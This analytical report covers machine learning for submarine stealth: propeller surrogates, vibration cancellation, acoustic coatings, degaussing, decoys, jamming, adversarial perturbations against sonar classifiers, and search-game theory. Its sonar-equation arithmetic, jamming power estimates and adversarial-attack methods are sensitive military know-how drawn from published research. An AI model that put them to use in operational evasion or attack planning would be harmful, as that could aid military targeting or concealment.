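Navies have few recordings of the submarines they hunt, but they can record their own whenever they like. They can put sensors inside the hull, run one pump at a time and measure the result from outside. Machine learning for quieting therefore starts with much better data than machine learning for detection. Published studies, though, mostly report simulated gains in efficiency or better predictions of noise, and a 5 dB reduction measured on full-size ferries came from conventional engineering.

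### Where the signature comes from

An SSBN's machinery, its propulsor (a propeller, or a pump-jet with its blades inside a duct) and the water flowing past its hull all make noise. The submarine also reflects sonar pulses and distorts the Earth's magnetic field.

| Source | Usual remedy | What learning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Flexible mounts, damping | Vibration control, early warning of faults |
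| Propulsor | Blade shape, slow turning | Faster search through designs |
| Flow | Smooth hull, low speed | Prediction of pressure on the hull |
| Echo | Sound-absorbing coating | New coating designs |
| Magnetic field | Coils carrying an opposing current | Better choice of currents |

Noise from separate sources adds up as power, so the loudest source matters most. Suppose that in one frequency band a submarine's machinery produces 110 dB, its propulsor 107 dB and the flow 104 dB, for a total of 112.4 dB. Quieting the machinery by 10 dB lowers the total by only 3.1 dB, because the propulsor is now the loudest source. Quieting the machinery by another 10 dB lowers it by only another 0.5 dB, so designers have to quiet all the sources together.

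### Searching through more designs

Engineers can simulate the water flowing around a proposed propeller, but detailed simulations take a lot of time and computing power. A propeller with 20 adjustable dimensions, each with three possible values, has about 3.5 billion versions, which is too many to simulate.

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. An engineer might simulate 1,000 designs, train a network to predict noise and efficiency from their dimensions, and then use the network to score millions of other designs in minutes. Portillo-Juan, Saettone and colleagues (2024) review this field in *Hydro-acoustic optimization of propellers* and find that neural networks and surrogates are replacing genetic algorithms, which improve designs by combining and mutating the best ones. Designers can also use such searches to suppress cavitation, the noisy bubbles that form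 and collapse on the blades. Serani points out that the search takes far more computation when there are many dimensions, and that techniques for reducing their number help.

A search that uses a surrogate tends to pick designs whose noise the surrogate underestimates. Suppose the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 2 dB, and an engineer picks the quietest of 10,000 designs that are in fact all equally loud. The winner will look nearly 8 dB quieter than average. Engineers therefore have to run the slow simulation again on the best candidates, and preferably add the results to the training data and repeat the search. Another safeguard is to build physics into the model, as *Physically plausible propeller noise prediction via recursive corrections* (Kalikatzarakis, Coraddu and colleagues, 2023) does by combining prior knowledge of propeller noise with experimental data.

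*Adjoint-based shape optimization of a ship hull using a Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2026) used a neural network to approximate the propeller's effect while an optimiser reshaped the hull. The best hull had over 8% less resistance, and a full simulation that included the propeller confirmed the gain. The study covered a surface ship and did not measure noise. If machinery noise rose in proportion to engine power, 8% less power would make a vessel only about 0.4 dB quieter.

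Pump-jets are closer to what modern submarines use. *Design of pump-jet propulsor based on data-driven optimization method* (2025) reports a simulated design that is 7.67% more efficient than the original and has smoother pressure over the blades, but it gives no noise figure. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Multi-Objective Fluid-Acoustic Shape Optimization* (2024) addresses noise directly, using a surrogate model to improve flow and sound together.

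Flow noise depends heavily on scale. *Neural Network-Based Prediction Model for Wall Pressure Spectrum of Underwater Vehicle* (2024) trained a network on 168 water-tunnel measurements to predict the pressure fluctuations on a vehicle's surface. Its predictions were accurate up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow can become) of 3.86 million. The Reynolds number for a 170-metre SSBN moving at five knots is roughly a hundred times higher, so the network would be extrapolating far beyond its data.

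### From simulation to the sea

Simulations leave out wear, fouling, manufacturing errors and much of the interaction between hull and propulsor. Two projects on surface vessels went beyond simulation, though both used conventional flow simulation to design the propellers.

SCHOTTEL, a propeller manufacturer, reports in *Quieter oceans* that new propellers on Canadian ferries were on average 5 dB quieter than the originals, despite being 30 cm smaller in diameter. Under spherical spreading, that cuts the distance at which a listener can hear the ferry by 44%. The company doesn't say which frequencies the average covers.

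Clear Seas, a Canadian research centre on shipping, reports on a new propeller for the Canadian navy's Orca-class training vessels (unrelated to Boeing's Orca drone). The existing propeller starts to cavitate at about 8.5 knots. In tank tests with a 12-foot model, the new one stayed free of cavitation up to about 14 knots, or just above 12 knots after allowing for wind, waves and fouling. Nobody has yet confirmed this on a full-size vessel. A quieter version, free of cavitation up to nearly 16 knots, would be too heavy for the ship.

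An SSBN on patrol would gain less from such work, because it moves slowly and the pressure at depth already suppresses cavitation. Europe is only starting to test whole underwater vehicles. According to Defense Mirror's *EU Launches Project to Cut Noise from Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, the SPHYDA project will build a drone, test it in tanks and then measure its noise outdoors. It runs until late 2029.

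Better design software also can't replace skilled work in the shipyard. Stefanick compares submarine quieting with building jet engines, which China struggled with for years. Both need technicians who can make parts to very fine tolerances, assemble them and maintain them.

### Cancelling vibration and catching faults

At low speed, machinery is usually the main source of a submarine's noise. Flexible mounts stop much of the vibration from reaching the hull, but they work poorly at low frequencies. Active control counters the remaining vibration with a sensor that measures it, a controller that calculates the opposite motion, and an actuator that produces that motion.

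The timing has to be very accurate. If the opposing vibration has exactly the right strength but is out of step by an angle φ, the fraction of the amplitude that remains is

2 sin(φ/2)

In active noise control, a phase error of 10 degrees in the cancelling signal leaves 17% of the noise's amplitude, a reduction of 15 dB. An error of 60 degrees does not reduce the noise at all, and a larger error makes the submarine louder. Ten degrees corresponds to a timing error of 0.28 milliseconds at 100 Hz and 0.028 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz.

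Vibration controllers have long adjusted their own settings to reduce the vibration that remains. They usually assume that a structure responds in proportion to the force on it. Rubber mounts don't quite do this, because they stiffen as they compress, so a neural network that models their real response could cancel more vibration. *Advances in the Application of Intelligent Algorithms* (2025) reviews learned methods for controlling hydrodynamic noise, with energy efficiency as a main goal.

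Machines also get noisier as they wear. A damaged spot on the outer ring of a ball bearing makes a small knock each time a ball rolls over it. If the bearing has nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they run in, and the shaft turns 25 times a second, the knocks come 90 times a second and add a 90 Hz tone that a hunter can look for. A network trained on the vibration of healthy machines can flag the change in a pump while the tone is still faint, so the crew can switch to another one.

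*A Review of Machine Learning for Cavitation Intensity Recognition* (2025) covers similar monitoring in industrial machinery, where it is used mainly to keep equipment running. The benefit for stealth is a plausible inference. Stefanick expects SSBN survival over the next 20 years to depend more on maintenance and gradual updates to machinery than on major design changes.

### Coatings that weaken the echo

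Quiet machinery does nothing against active sonar. The active sonar equation is

SE = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG) − DT

Here SL is the loudness of the sonar's own pulse, and the transmission loss counts twice because the sound travels out and back. TS, the target strength, measures how strongly the submarine reflects sound. A coating that absorbs 90% of the sound lowers TS by 10 dB. Under spherical spreading the two-way loss is 40 log₁₀ R, so the coating cuts the sonar's range by 44%. Making the submarine 10 dB quieter would cut a passive sonar's range by 68%.

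Low frequencies are the main difficulty. A simple absorbing layer works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is 37 cm at 1,000 Hz and 1.25 metres at 300 Hz. No submarine can carry a rubber layer that thick over its whole hull. Designers therefore put cavities or solid pieces inside the rubber. These resonate and turn sound into heat in a much thinner layer. Engineers call such structures acoustic metamaterials.

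The number of possible patterns is huge, so researchers use inverse design, in which they specify the absorption they want and a program looks for a structure that provides it. Training a network to go straight from absorption to structure is risky because several structures can absorb sound equally well, and the network may average them into one that doesn't work. It is safer to train a network to predict absorption from structure, then adjust the structure until the prediction matches the target. *A machine learning accelerated inverse design of underwater acoustic polyurethane coatings* (2022) applied inverse design to coatings with cylindrical voids. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Sound Absorption Mechanism and Bidirectional Prediction*, combined several learned models to predict absorption from structure and structure from absorption for a coating of rubber layers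 and perforated panels.

One objection to these designs is water pressure, which at a depth of 300 metres is about 31 times that at the surface. *An efficient approach for broadband sound absorption using periodic multi-layer solid inclusions* points out that cavities make rubber less able to withstand this pressure, which also reduces absorption, and proposes solid inclusions instead. A coating that works well in a simulation at surface pressure may therefore fail at depth.

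*Design of ultra-thin underwater acoustic metasurface for broadband low-frequency diffuse reflection by deep neural networks* describes a thin surface, designed using neural networks, that scatters sound in many directions instead of absorbing it. Ordinary absorbers perform poorly below 1 kHz. Scattering the sound weakens the echo that returns to the transmitting ship. It should help less against sonars that listen from several places at once, because they can pick up sound scattered in other directions.

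A submarine can also try to cancel the echo by transmitting an opposing wave. *Design and Analysis of an Active Reflection Controller* describes a controller that accounts for the angle at which the sound arrives. The timing must be as precise as in vibration control, but the hunter chooses the pulse, and a mistake makes the submarine easier to find.

It may be possible to reduce submarines' echoes much further. *Boundary-induced medium mapping enables air-equivalent acoustic propagation and perfect absorption in water* (2026) describes a way to make sound travel in water as it would in air and to absorb it completely. An SSBN would need the method to work over thousands of square metres of curved hull, under pressure and for years.

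### Cancelling the magnetic field

Ships reduce their magnetic fields by degaussing, running current through coils in the hull to produce an opposing field. Choosing the right currents is hard because part of the hull's magnetism changes with the ship's heading and position on the Earth. Steel also shows hysteresis, meaning its magnetism depends on past fields as well as the present one.

*Remote-sensing based control of 3D magnetic fields using machine learning* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment, without a ship, in which a neural network controlled a magnetic field using sensors placed some distance away, as a degaussing system must. A linear method failed because of hysteresis. A simple network also had trouble because it averaged the two values that the field could take depending on its history, so the researchers gave the network information about the field's recent past.

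Zhou, Zhang and colleagues model and extrapolate a ship's magnetic field in *Ship Magnetic Field Modeling and Extrapolation Based on a Convolutional Neural Network*. A crew could use such a model to estimate, from onboard sensors, what an aircraft overhead would measure. Tian, Yu and colleagues study where to put degaussing coils and how much current each should carry in *Degaussing Coil Deployment and Degaussing Current Optimization Strategy for Ship Partition*.

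Under the cube law, cutting the field to a tenth reduces a 1 km detection range to about 460 metres. An aircraft 100 metres above the sea, hunting a submarine 300 metres down, would then search a strip about 470 metres wide instead of one 1.8 km wide. If the field fell to a sixteenth of its original strength, the aircraft would miss the submarine even from directly overhead.

*Spatiotemporal characteristics of submarine magnetic anomaly* (2025) simulated evasive manoeuvres and found that an emergency dive hides a submarine's magnetic trace better than a turn at constant depth. The best manoeuvre combined a particular turn to the right with a change of depth.

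### Predicting one's own detectability

A submarine commander wants to know how far away a hunter could hear the boat. Calculating that distance means solving the passive sonar equation from the hider's side by estimating the boat's own noise, predicting how it fades with distance, and finding the range at which the hunter's signal excess reaches zero.

Vibration sensors on a submarine's hull can supply a first estimate of the noise it radiates. *A Rapid Prediction Method for Underwater Vehicle Radiated Noise* (2026), by researchers at the China Ship Research and Development Academy, trained networks to predict noise in the water from vibration in the structure. The researchers put 20 vibration sensors in a 6.4-metre model in a lake, shook it with exciters, and recorded the sound 10 metres away. In four test conditions, 96% of the predictions for frequency bands between 100 and 2,000 Hz were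 within 3 dB of the measured level. Each prediction took nine seconds.

That score somewhat overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because the researchers chose which sensors and frequencies to use partly by checking the error on the same four conditions. Without that selection, 91% of predictions were within 3 dB. The model also had no moving propulsor, so the test covered only structural vibration. The same paper mentions field tests of a German naval monitoring system, which could underestimate noise by about 6 dB if its sensors missed an important source. Under spherical spreading, hunters could then detect the submarine from twice as far away as its crew believed.

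The noise that reaches a hunter also depends on direction and depth. In *Neural Radiated-Noise Fields for Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Noise Spectrum Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how loud a 1.1-metre drone would sound at any point in a reservoir. Its inputs were the positions of the drone and the listener, the drone's heading and the frequency. With about 15 hours of recordings between 50 and 5,000 Hz, the network's average error was 3.5 dB. The error was smallest at new horizontal positions, at about 2.6 dB, and largest at depths greater than those in the training data, at 4.1 dB. An error of 3.5 dB means that a predicted detection range of 2 km could be anything from 1.3 to 3 km. Errors would probably be larger in the open sea, since the reservoir was only 17 metres deep and the network was trained only on data from there.

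Many of these methods come from efforts to protect whales. *Continual Learning of Range-Dependent Transmission Loss for Underwater Acoustic* (2024) trained a network to predict how much a ship's noise fades before it reaches a distant marine mammal, quickly enough to use during a voyage. *A Physics-Guided Probabilistic Surrogate Modeling Framework for Digital Twins* (2025) adds a measure of uncertainty to predictions of radiated noise, and *MUTE-DSS* (2025) plans ship routes to keep that noise low. A navy could use the same methods to predict what an enemy submarine would hear. But it would have to guess where the enemy is and how good its sonar is, and because those guesses are so uncertain, the safest plan is to assume the enemy is very capable.

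Hiding and listening also conflict. Sound fades by the same amount in both directions, so a submarine in a shadow zone that blocks its noise from a hunter also can't hear the hunter. *Stochastic Control of Observer Trajectories in Bearings-only Tracking* (2017) describes a way to choose a route that lets a submarine hear its targets while keeping its own detection range as short as possible. Towing a listening array at a different depth from the hull can ease the conflict.

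### Does more quieting still pay?

Stefanick argues that as submarines get quieter and the oceans noisier, further quieting eventually stops making a useful difference to detection. The reason must be that halving a short detection range achieves less than halving a long one. Quieting still shortens the range after a submarine's noise falls below the background, because an array can detect such signals and every 6 dB of quieting halves the range under spherical spreading.

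The search campaign described earlier, in which two SSNs look for each of five SSBNs, shows the effect. The table uses the hypothetical hunter from the first section, who hears a 120 dB submarine at 2 km.

| Submarine's noise | Detection range | Time constant | All five found in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 dB | 8 km | 78 days | 59% |
| 126 dB | 4 km | 156 days | 15% |
| 120 dB | 2 km | 313 days | 1.6% |
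| 114 dB | 1 km | 625 days | 0.1% |

Quieting a submarine from 132 to 126 dB lowers the attacker's chance of success by 44 percentage points, but quieting it from 120 to 114 dB lowers it by only 1.5. By then the attacker's chance is already very low, and other sensors matter more. A magnetometer with a 1 km range detects the 114 dB submarine as far away as the sonar does, and further quieting would not reduce the magnetometer's range.

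Quieting is also expensive. The US Navy is spending more than $100 billion on 12 Columbia-class SSBNs to replace its Ohio class, which Stefanick considers probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. That figure covers entire submarines, so it doesn't show what the last few decibels cost, but it explains why designers hesitate to add weight and complexity for a small gain.

There are still reasons to keep making submarines quieter. Extra quieting guards against better sonar. Quieter machinery also interferes less with a submarine's own hydrophones, so the submarine hears hunters sooner. Countries with louder boats have much more to gain. Chinese accounts from the 2000s put China's Type 094 SSBN at 120 dB, on a par with American Los Angeles-class SSNs, while US naval intelligence in 2009 rated it as easier to detect than Russia's Akula class.

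Echoes and magnetic fields can still be reduced more than radiated noise can, at least for the quietest submarines. But hull design has only a marginal effect on wakes, as Stefanick notes.

### Hulls last decades, software does not

The Navy plans to keep each Columbia-class submarine in service for 42 years. A crew can load new software during or between patrols, and a shipyard can replace a propulsor or coating during a major overhaul. But the hull's size and shape, and the way it holds the machinery, barely change during that time. Surrogate models can shorten the time needed to design a new class, but not the years a shipyard needs to build it.

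Finders can therefore improve faster than a submarine's basic noise level can be reduced. If better processing gave finders 1 dB every four years, they would gain about 10 dB on a submarine that stayed the same throughout its roughly 40-year life, and would hear it from more than three times as far away. Gains from processing can't continue indefinitely, because the best possible detector sets a limit. Finders also need better arrays and submarines, which take years to build too.

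Submarines can update their software as quickly as the forces hunting them. Route planning, vibration control, degaussing and fault detection can all improve without a new hull if the boat already has enough sensors, actuators and computing power. Holmes (2015), in *Is the Age of the Nuclear Submarine About to End?*, expected a long series of measures and countermeasures rather than a sudden end to concealment. An SSBN designed today has to last through many of them, so spare space, power and cabling for future equipment may be worth more than another decibel of quieting at launch.

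## Decoys, jamming and inputs that fool classifiers

Besides quieting a submarine, a hider can send out decoys that sound like one, jam the finder's sonar with noise, or emit sounds designed to make the finder's classifier err. Decoys and jamming predate machine learning. Learning may make decoys more convincing, and finders that rely on learned classifiers give hiders something new to attack.

### Decoys

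The simplest decoy is an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick points out that a navy can record one of its own SSBNs and play the recording in a loop. An SSN that wants to stay hidden can investigate only by listening. Shallow water helps the decoy because sound that has travelled a long way through it loses the high frequencies that might distinguish a recording from a real boat. The SSN then has to come closer, which takes time and may bring it within range of the defenders' sensors.

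Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more capable decoy, the Surrogat, which is a large battery-powered UUV. The company says it can travel about 1,400 km, recharge from a mother ship or an underwater docking station, lay a false trail, and lure hunters away from the submarine it accompanies. It can also use active sonar, which an SSBN avoids. Stefanick cautions that outsiders can't confirm whether the Surrogat is in service or how reliable it is.

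If the stated range holds at five knots, one charge lasts about six days. Keeping a single decoy moving throughout a 70-day SSBN patrol would take 11 or 12 charges, and recharging is much easier near home than in the open ocean.

### How much time decoys cost

Decoys slow a search in the same way as other false contacts. If an SSN meets r of them per hour of searching and needs h hours to dismiss each one, the time constant grows from T to

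T × (1 + r h)

Suppose the defenders in Stefanick's campaign put ten decoys in each SSBN's patrol area, all as loud as the SSBN. An SSN then meets a decoy about every 300 hours. If dismissing it takes a day, r h is 24/300, or 0.08.

| Decoys in each area | Time to dismiss one | Time constant | All five SSBNs found in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.5 days | 75% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 63 days | 75% |
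| 10 | 1 day | 67.5 days | 70% |
| 10 | 1 week | 98 days | 42% |
| 100 | 1 day | 113 days | 32% |

Ten decoys that an SSN can dismiss in an hour achieve almost nothing. A decoy that takes seven times as long to dismiss is worth seven ordinary ones, and better software is probably cheaper than six more drones. If machine learning helps decoys, it will mostly do so by raising h, the time needed to dismiss each one.

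Defenders can also raise r by making decoys louder. Under spherical spreading, making a decoy 10 dB louder lets an SSN hear it from about three times as far away, so the SSN meets it about three times as often. The extra loudness doesn't expose the decoy at first, because a distant loud source sounds much like a nearby quiet one. But once the SSN has manoeuvred to estimate the distance, it can work out that the source is too loud to be an SSBN.

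The table assumes that the crew always recognises a decoy eventually. If the crew never can, the first contact in an area with ten decoys has a one in 11 chance of being the real SSBN. The chance that the first contact is the real SSBN in all five areas is about one in 160,000. An attacker would have to follow or sink all 55 contacts to be sure of getting all five SSBNs.

### Jamming

Jamming raises the noise level in the sonar equation. The hypothetical hunter from the first section hears a 120 dB submarine 2 km away when the noise is 68 dB. Raising the noise by 6 dB halves that range. A jammer 10 km from the hunter can do this by radiating about 153 dB in the same narrow band. The hunter's array can partly shut out noise from one direction. If it reduces the jamming by 20 dB, the jammer needs 173 dB, which is still less than 2 watts of sound.

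Several jammers on different bearings are harder to filter out than one. Stefanick cites work by Xiong and colleagues on how to arrange jammers against a network of underwater sensors. But jamming gives away the jammer's position, suggests to the hunter that something nearby needs protecting, and interferes with friendly sonar.

Sensors above the sea can also be deceived. Laser light returning from deep water is so faint that a fairly weak light at the surface, pointed at the satellite, could mask it or create a false contact. Radar is harder to deceive, because a jammer can insert a false target into a radar image only if its operator knows the satellite's position very accurately.

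### Synthetic submarine noise

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of recordings and produces new ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes fakes while another is trained to distinguish them from real recordings, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible picture of a sound remains.

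Marine researchers mostly use generative models to enlarge small training sets. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on 90% synthetic and 10% real data performed about as well as models trained only on real data. *Advancing Marine Bioacoustics with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes a test of several generators, including a GAN and a diffusion model, as sources of extra killer-whale calls for training a classifier. *Underwater Acoustic Signal Denoising Algorithms* (2024), another survey, reports that other ways of altering real recordings improved accuracy and robustness more than GANs did.

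Such results suggest that a classifier can learn from synthetic sound, but convincing a sonar crew that has hours to listen is a harder test. *The Effects of Signal-to-Noise Ratio on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) notes that researchers have no standard way to judge the quality of synthetic audio, and that faint, noisy recordings make it harder to generate. The second problem is worse for finders, whose recordings of foreign submarines are mostly faint, than for a navy recording its own boats at close range.

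A generative model could improve on a looped recording in three ways, which differ in value. The first is variation. A loop repeats exactly, so a hunter can detect it by comparing a recording with a copy of itself delayed by the length of the loop. For broadband hiss, this comparison is about as sensitive as measuring energy. If the decoy plays a one-minute loop at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 over a bandwidth of 100 Hz, then d is about 8, so two minutes of listening would in principle expose it, though a changing sea would blur the match. A generative model never has to repeat itself, but a ten-hour recording doesn't repeat for ten hours either, so variation alone is a weak reason to use machine learning.

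A decoy that responds to the searcher is more valuable. An SSBN that hears a hunter may turn or slow down, which changes its tones and hiss. A fixed recording can't reproduce those changes. A model that produces the right sound for any speed, combined with software that steers the drone as a commander would steer a submarine, could keep an SSN's crew interested for much longer. The decoy would also need to answer active sonar. A pulse that strikes a 170-metre hull end-on returns an echo lasting about 0.23 seconds, so a short drone would have to transmit an artificial echo whose length varies with the direction of the pulse.

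The hardest requirement for a decoy is consistency across sensors. Hydrophones in different places will locate it at the same position, because it is making sound there. But at a distance of 1 km, a submarine seen from the side spans nearly 10 degrees, so an array that can separate directions a few degrees apart could detect that the decoy's machinery and propulsor noise come from the same point. The drone also lacks thousands of tonnes of steel and the wake of a large hull. It could carry a magnet to imitate the steel, but an audio model can't help with that.

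Stefanick expects generative AI to improve deception rather than revolutionise it, because playing a recording is already easy. The arithmetic above broadly supports him, except for decoys that respond, which could raise h by a large factor.

### Small changes that make a classifier err

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, in a way chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the error. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

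x̂ = x + α × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original spectrogram, x̂ is the altered one, L is the network's error, and ∇ₓL is how the error changes with each point of the spectrogram. The value at every point changes by the same small amount, α, in whichever direction increases the error.

Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A spectrogram of 512 by 128 points has 65,536 values. If a classifier added these values with equal weight, random changes of size α would mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by √65,536 × α, or 256α. Changes of the same size that all pushed in one direction would shift the total by 65,536α, which is 256 times as much.

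*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) applied this method, and a stronger one that repeats it in small steps, to four networks that classify ships. Before the attack, all four scored over 90% on ShipsEar and about 78% on DeepShip. The strongest changes cut accuracy to below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip, about what guessing would achieve. On DeepShip, the repeated method took three of the four networks to almost zero. The changes were 14 to 25 dB weaker than the signal, or between 4% and 0.3% of its power, and the altered spectrograms looked nearly the same as the originals.

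The experiment is a poor guide to what would happen at sea for two reasons. The attackers had full access to each network, including its weights, whereas a navy would keep its classifier secret. They also edited the spectrograms in software, after the sound had reached the computer. A hider would have to break into the hunter's systems to do that, and would then have better options than editing spectrograms.

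The scores before the attack were probably inflated, because the researchers split the data between training and testing by five-second clip rather than by recording, so clips from the same recording could appear in both. The network may therefore have been less accurate on unfamiliar ships even before the attack. The fall to almost zero is still striking, because random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right.

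### Attacking through the water

A submarine can alter a hunter's spectrogram only by adding sound to the sea. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) describes a submarine that has to pass an acoustic detector that feeds spectrograms to a neural network. A separate sound source emits a signal chosen to make the network miss the submarine while barely changing the spectrogram. The researchers used the wave equation to calculate how each candidate signal would sound at the detector, and found a signal that made the network err.

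Bassett and colleagues modelled the sea in their example as a two-dimensional rectangle. Their attacker needed to know the network, where the submarine and the source were, and how sound travelled between them and the detector. Bassett and colleagues suggest further research into a signal that would work in any background noise.

The hydrophone's position matters most when an attack has to remove energy from part of the spectrogram. Adding energy only requires sound of roughly the right loudness, but removing it requires cancelling sound that is already there. A phase error of 60 degrees in the cancelling signal leaves the sound as loud as before. At 300 Hz, where the wavelength is 5 metres, an error of about 0.8 metres in the distance to the hydrophone is enough to cause this. A hider who doesn't know where the hunter is can't estimate the distance that accurately.

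An attack that only adds sound increases the total energy reaching the hunter. It may lead a classifier to label a submarine as a merchant ship, but a conventional energy detector would be more likely to raise an alarm. Adversarial sound is therefore better suited to disguising a submarine than to concealing its presence, and the disguise works best against a hunter who has replaced the energy detector with a neural network.

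### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier during training and teaching it the correct answers for the altered inputs. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes one system that trained on sonar images with added noise and improved its detection score, mean average precision, by 8.9% on one dataset. It also describes attacks that researchers designed for side-scan sonar, based on how surfaces scatter sound, and used to make classifiers more robust.

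Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the attack takes ten steps, each example has to go through the network 11 times instead of once. In image recognition, adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A similar loss in sonar would be a serious problem, because almost everything a sonar picks up is ordinary, and a small rise in the false alarm rate can overwhelm a crew.

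Changing the input features is an easier but weaker defence. In the attacks on ship classifiers, MFCC, a more compressed representation of the sound, held up better against small changes. It lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack, with three networks scoring around 92% and the fourth nearly 90%. Under the strongest attack, all four still fell below 30%. Different networks also drifted towards different wrong answers, so a hunter who runs several at once may notice an attack when they disagree.

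The obvious defence against decoys is to check a contact with more than one kind of sensor. Suppose a decoy passes a listening test 90% of the time, an echo test 50% of the time and a magnetic test 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all three 4.5% of the time. But the echo test requires a sonar pulse, which reveals the SSN that sends it, and the magnetic test needs an aircraft within about a kilometre of the contact. In defended waters near an opponent's coast, the aircraft may not survive.

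Without any new sensor, a finder can check over time whether a contact behaves like a submarine. A battery-powered decoy has to stop and recharge, whereas an SSBN can keep moving for months. A contact that first appears in the middle of a patrol area, without having left port, is also suspicious. A finder with long, continuous tracks could identify many decoys from such behaviour, but one that gets only an occasional faint contact could not.

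### Is deception AI's "killer app"?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI will help those who hide at least as much as those who search. They were writing about war in general, in response to decades of predictions that sensors and computers would soon let commanders see everything on the battlefield.

Geist and Blumenthal argue that the imbalance in data that helps navies quieten their boats also helps them deceive. A hider can use the plentiful data on its own forces to design deceptions, and can fake some of the data that the finder collects. The finder needs genuine examples to detect fakes, and a hider can spoil those too, for instance by mixing artificial features into its real signals. They add that systems for combining data from many sensors rely on approximations, which a hider could learn to exploit. They call automated planners of such deceptions "fog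 of war machines".

The argument about spoiled examples is probably the most useful part for SSBNs. A navy could run a noisemaker on its submarines in peacetime, so that foreign recordings contain tones the boats won't make in war. A classifier trained on those recordings would rely on the wrong sounds. The noisemaker would make the boats easier to follow while it ran, so it suits short appearances where a navy expects to be overheard.

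Geist developed the case in a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Karadeniz's review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes its fog-of-war machines as systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) gives Geist's two reasons why better sensors and computers won't remove the uncertainty. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, and deciding which data to discount requires a theory that the data can't supply. The second, from computer science, is that as data accumulates, the work of finding a picture of the battlefield that fits all of it can grow faster than the available computing power.

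Lin notes that the book's computing argument applies to the worst possible cases. Real situations may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Submarine hunting looks like one of the easier cases. A tracker following five SSBNs and 50 decoys has far fewer objects to sort out than one following an army, and it can rule out most matches because submarines move slowly. Unreliable data is a much more serious problem here, because no amount of computing can distinguish an SSBN from a decoy if the sensors record the same thing for both.

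Lin also reports Geist's point that a state won't stand by while its nuclear forces become easier to find. It can test countermeasures against simulated attacks on its own submarines, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be. This advantage is only partial, because the finder's sensors and software are secret too, and adversarial sound in particular depends on knowing them. If a crew can retrain its sonar software in minutes, an attack tuned to last month's classifier may no longer work.

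Recent wars give the deception argument some support. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm* (Singer, 2025) cites Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which drones hidden in tractor-trailers destroyed valuable Russian aircraft despite satellite and sensor surveillance. According to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), Chinese troops practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feeding junk data to an opponent's AI. But an SSBN has few lookalikes at sea, so its owner has to build them, whereas a trailer can hide among thousands of identical trailers.

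A finder with several kinds of sensor and plenty of data could plausibly expose most decoys if it can bring those sensors to the contact, because imitating a submarine's sound is much easier than imitating its sound, echo, magnetism and endurance together. This argument is weak for an SSN searching alone in a bastion, which has only its passive sonar and can't stay in one place for long.

Neither side has publicly shown how well its case applies at sea. Geist and Blumenthal cite no sea trials, and the claims about the Surrogat's abilities come from its maker. The case for deception assumes that a decoy can stay convincing as a hunter approaches, while the opposing case assumes that the hunter can get different sensors to the same contact before it moves away. A trial could test both assumptions by measuring how many hours an experienced crew needs to dismiss a decoy, with and without help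 from other sensors. Navies may already know this from exercises, but they have good reason to keep it secret.

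## What happens when hiders and finders both learn

Hunters learn to recognise decoys and submarines learn to avoid new sonars, so how much machine learning helps either side depends on how the other responds. Theory and simulations suggest that when both sides use good tactics, most of their gains cancel out. Detection range, speed and the size of the sea then largely decide the result. One side can do much better for a while if its opponent is predictable or doesn't know that anything has changed.

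### The princess and the monster

In 1965 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs described a game in which a monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room. Both know the room's shape. The monster moves at a known speed and catches the princess when he comes within a short distance of her. She can move however she likes. The question is how long she can expect to stay free.

Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random spot, wait for a while, and then go to another. If she waits too long, a methodical monster can cover the room without searching anywhere twice. The monster should divide the room into narrow strips, pick one at random, search it, and pick again. When both play as well as possible, the average time to capture equals the time the monster needs to search the whole room once (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013, *On Search Games That Include Ambush*).

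That time is the random-search law's time constant, A/(Wv), and its average time to find a target. Gal's result shows that a clever searcher can't beat this average against a clever hider. The match is exact only when the detection range is tiny compared with the size of the search area. Stefanick's example, with a range of 10 km in a square 775 km across, comes fairly close.

The time constant in that example is 62.5 days. An SSBN that stayed in one place would last only about 31 days on average, because the hunters could search each part of the area once and would typically find it halfway through. Moving unpredictably doubles its expected survival, the same gain as becoming 6 dB quieter under spherical spreading. The SSBN has time to do this because a trip between two random points in the area averages about 400 km, which takes just over four days at 4 km/h.

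If hunters search as Gal recommends, no route-planning software could raise the average much above 62.5 days. An SSBN that moves like the princess can keep the average from falling much below that, whatever search software the hunters use. Learning an opponent's habits therefore helps only if the opponent behaves predictably.

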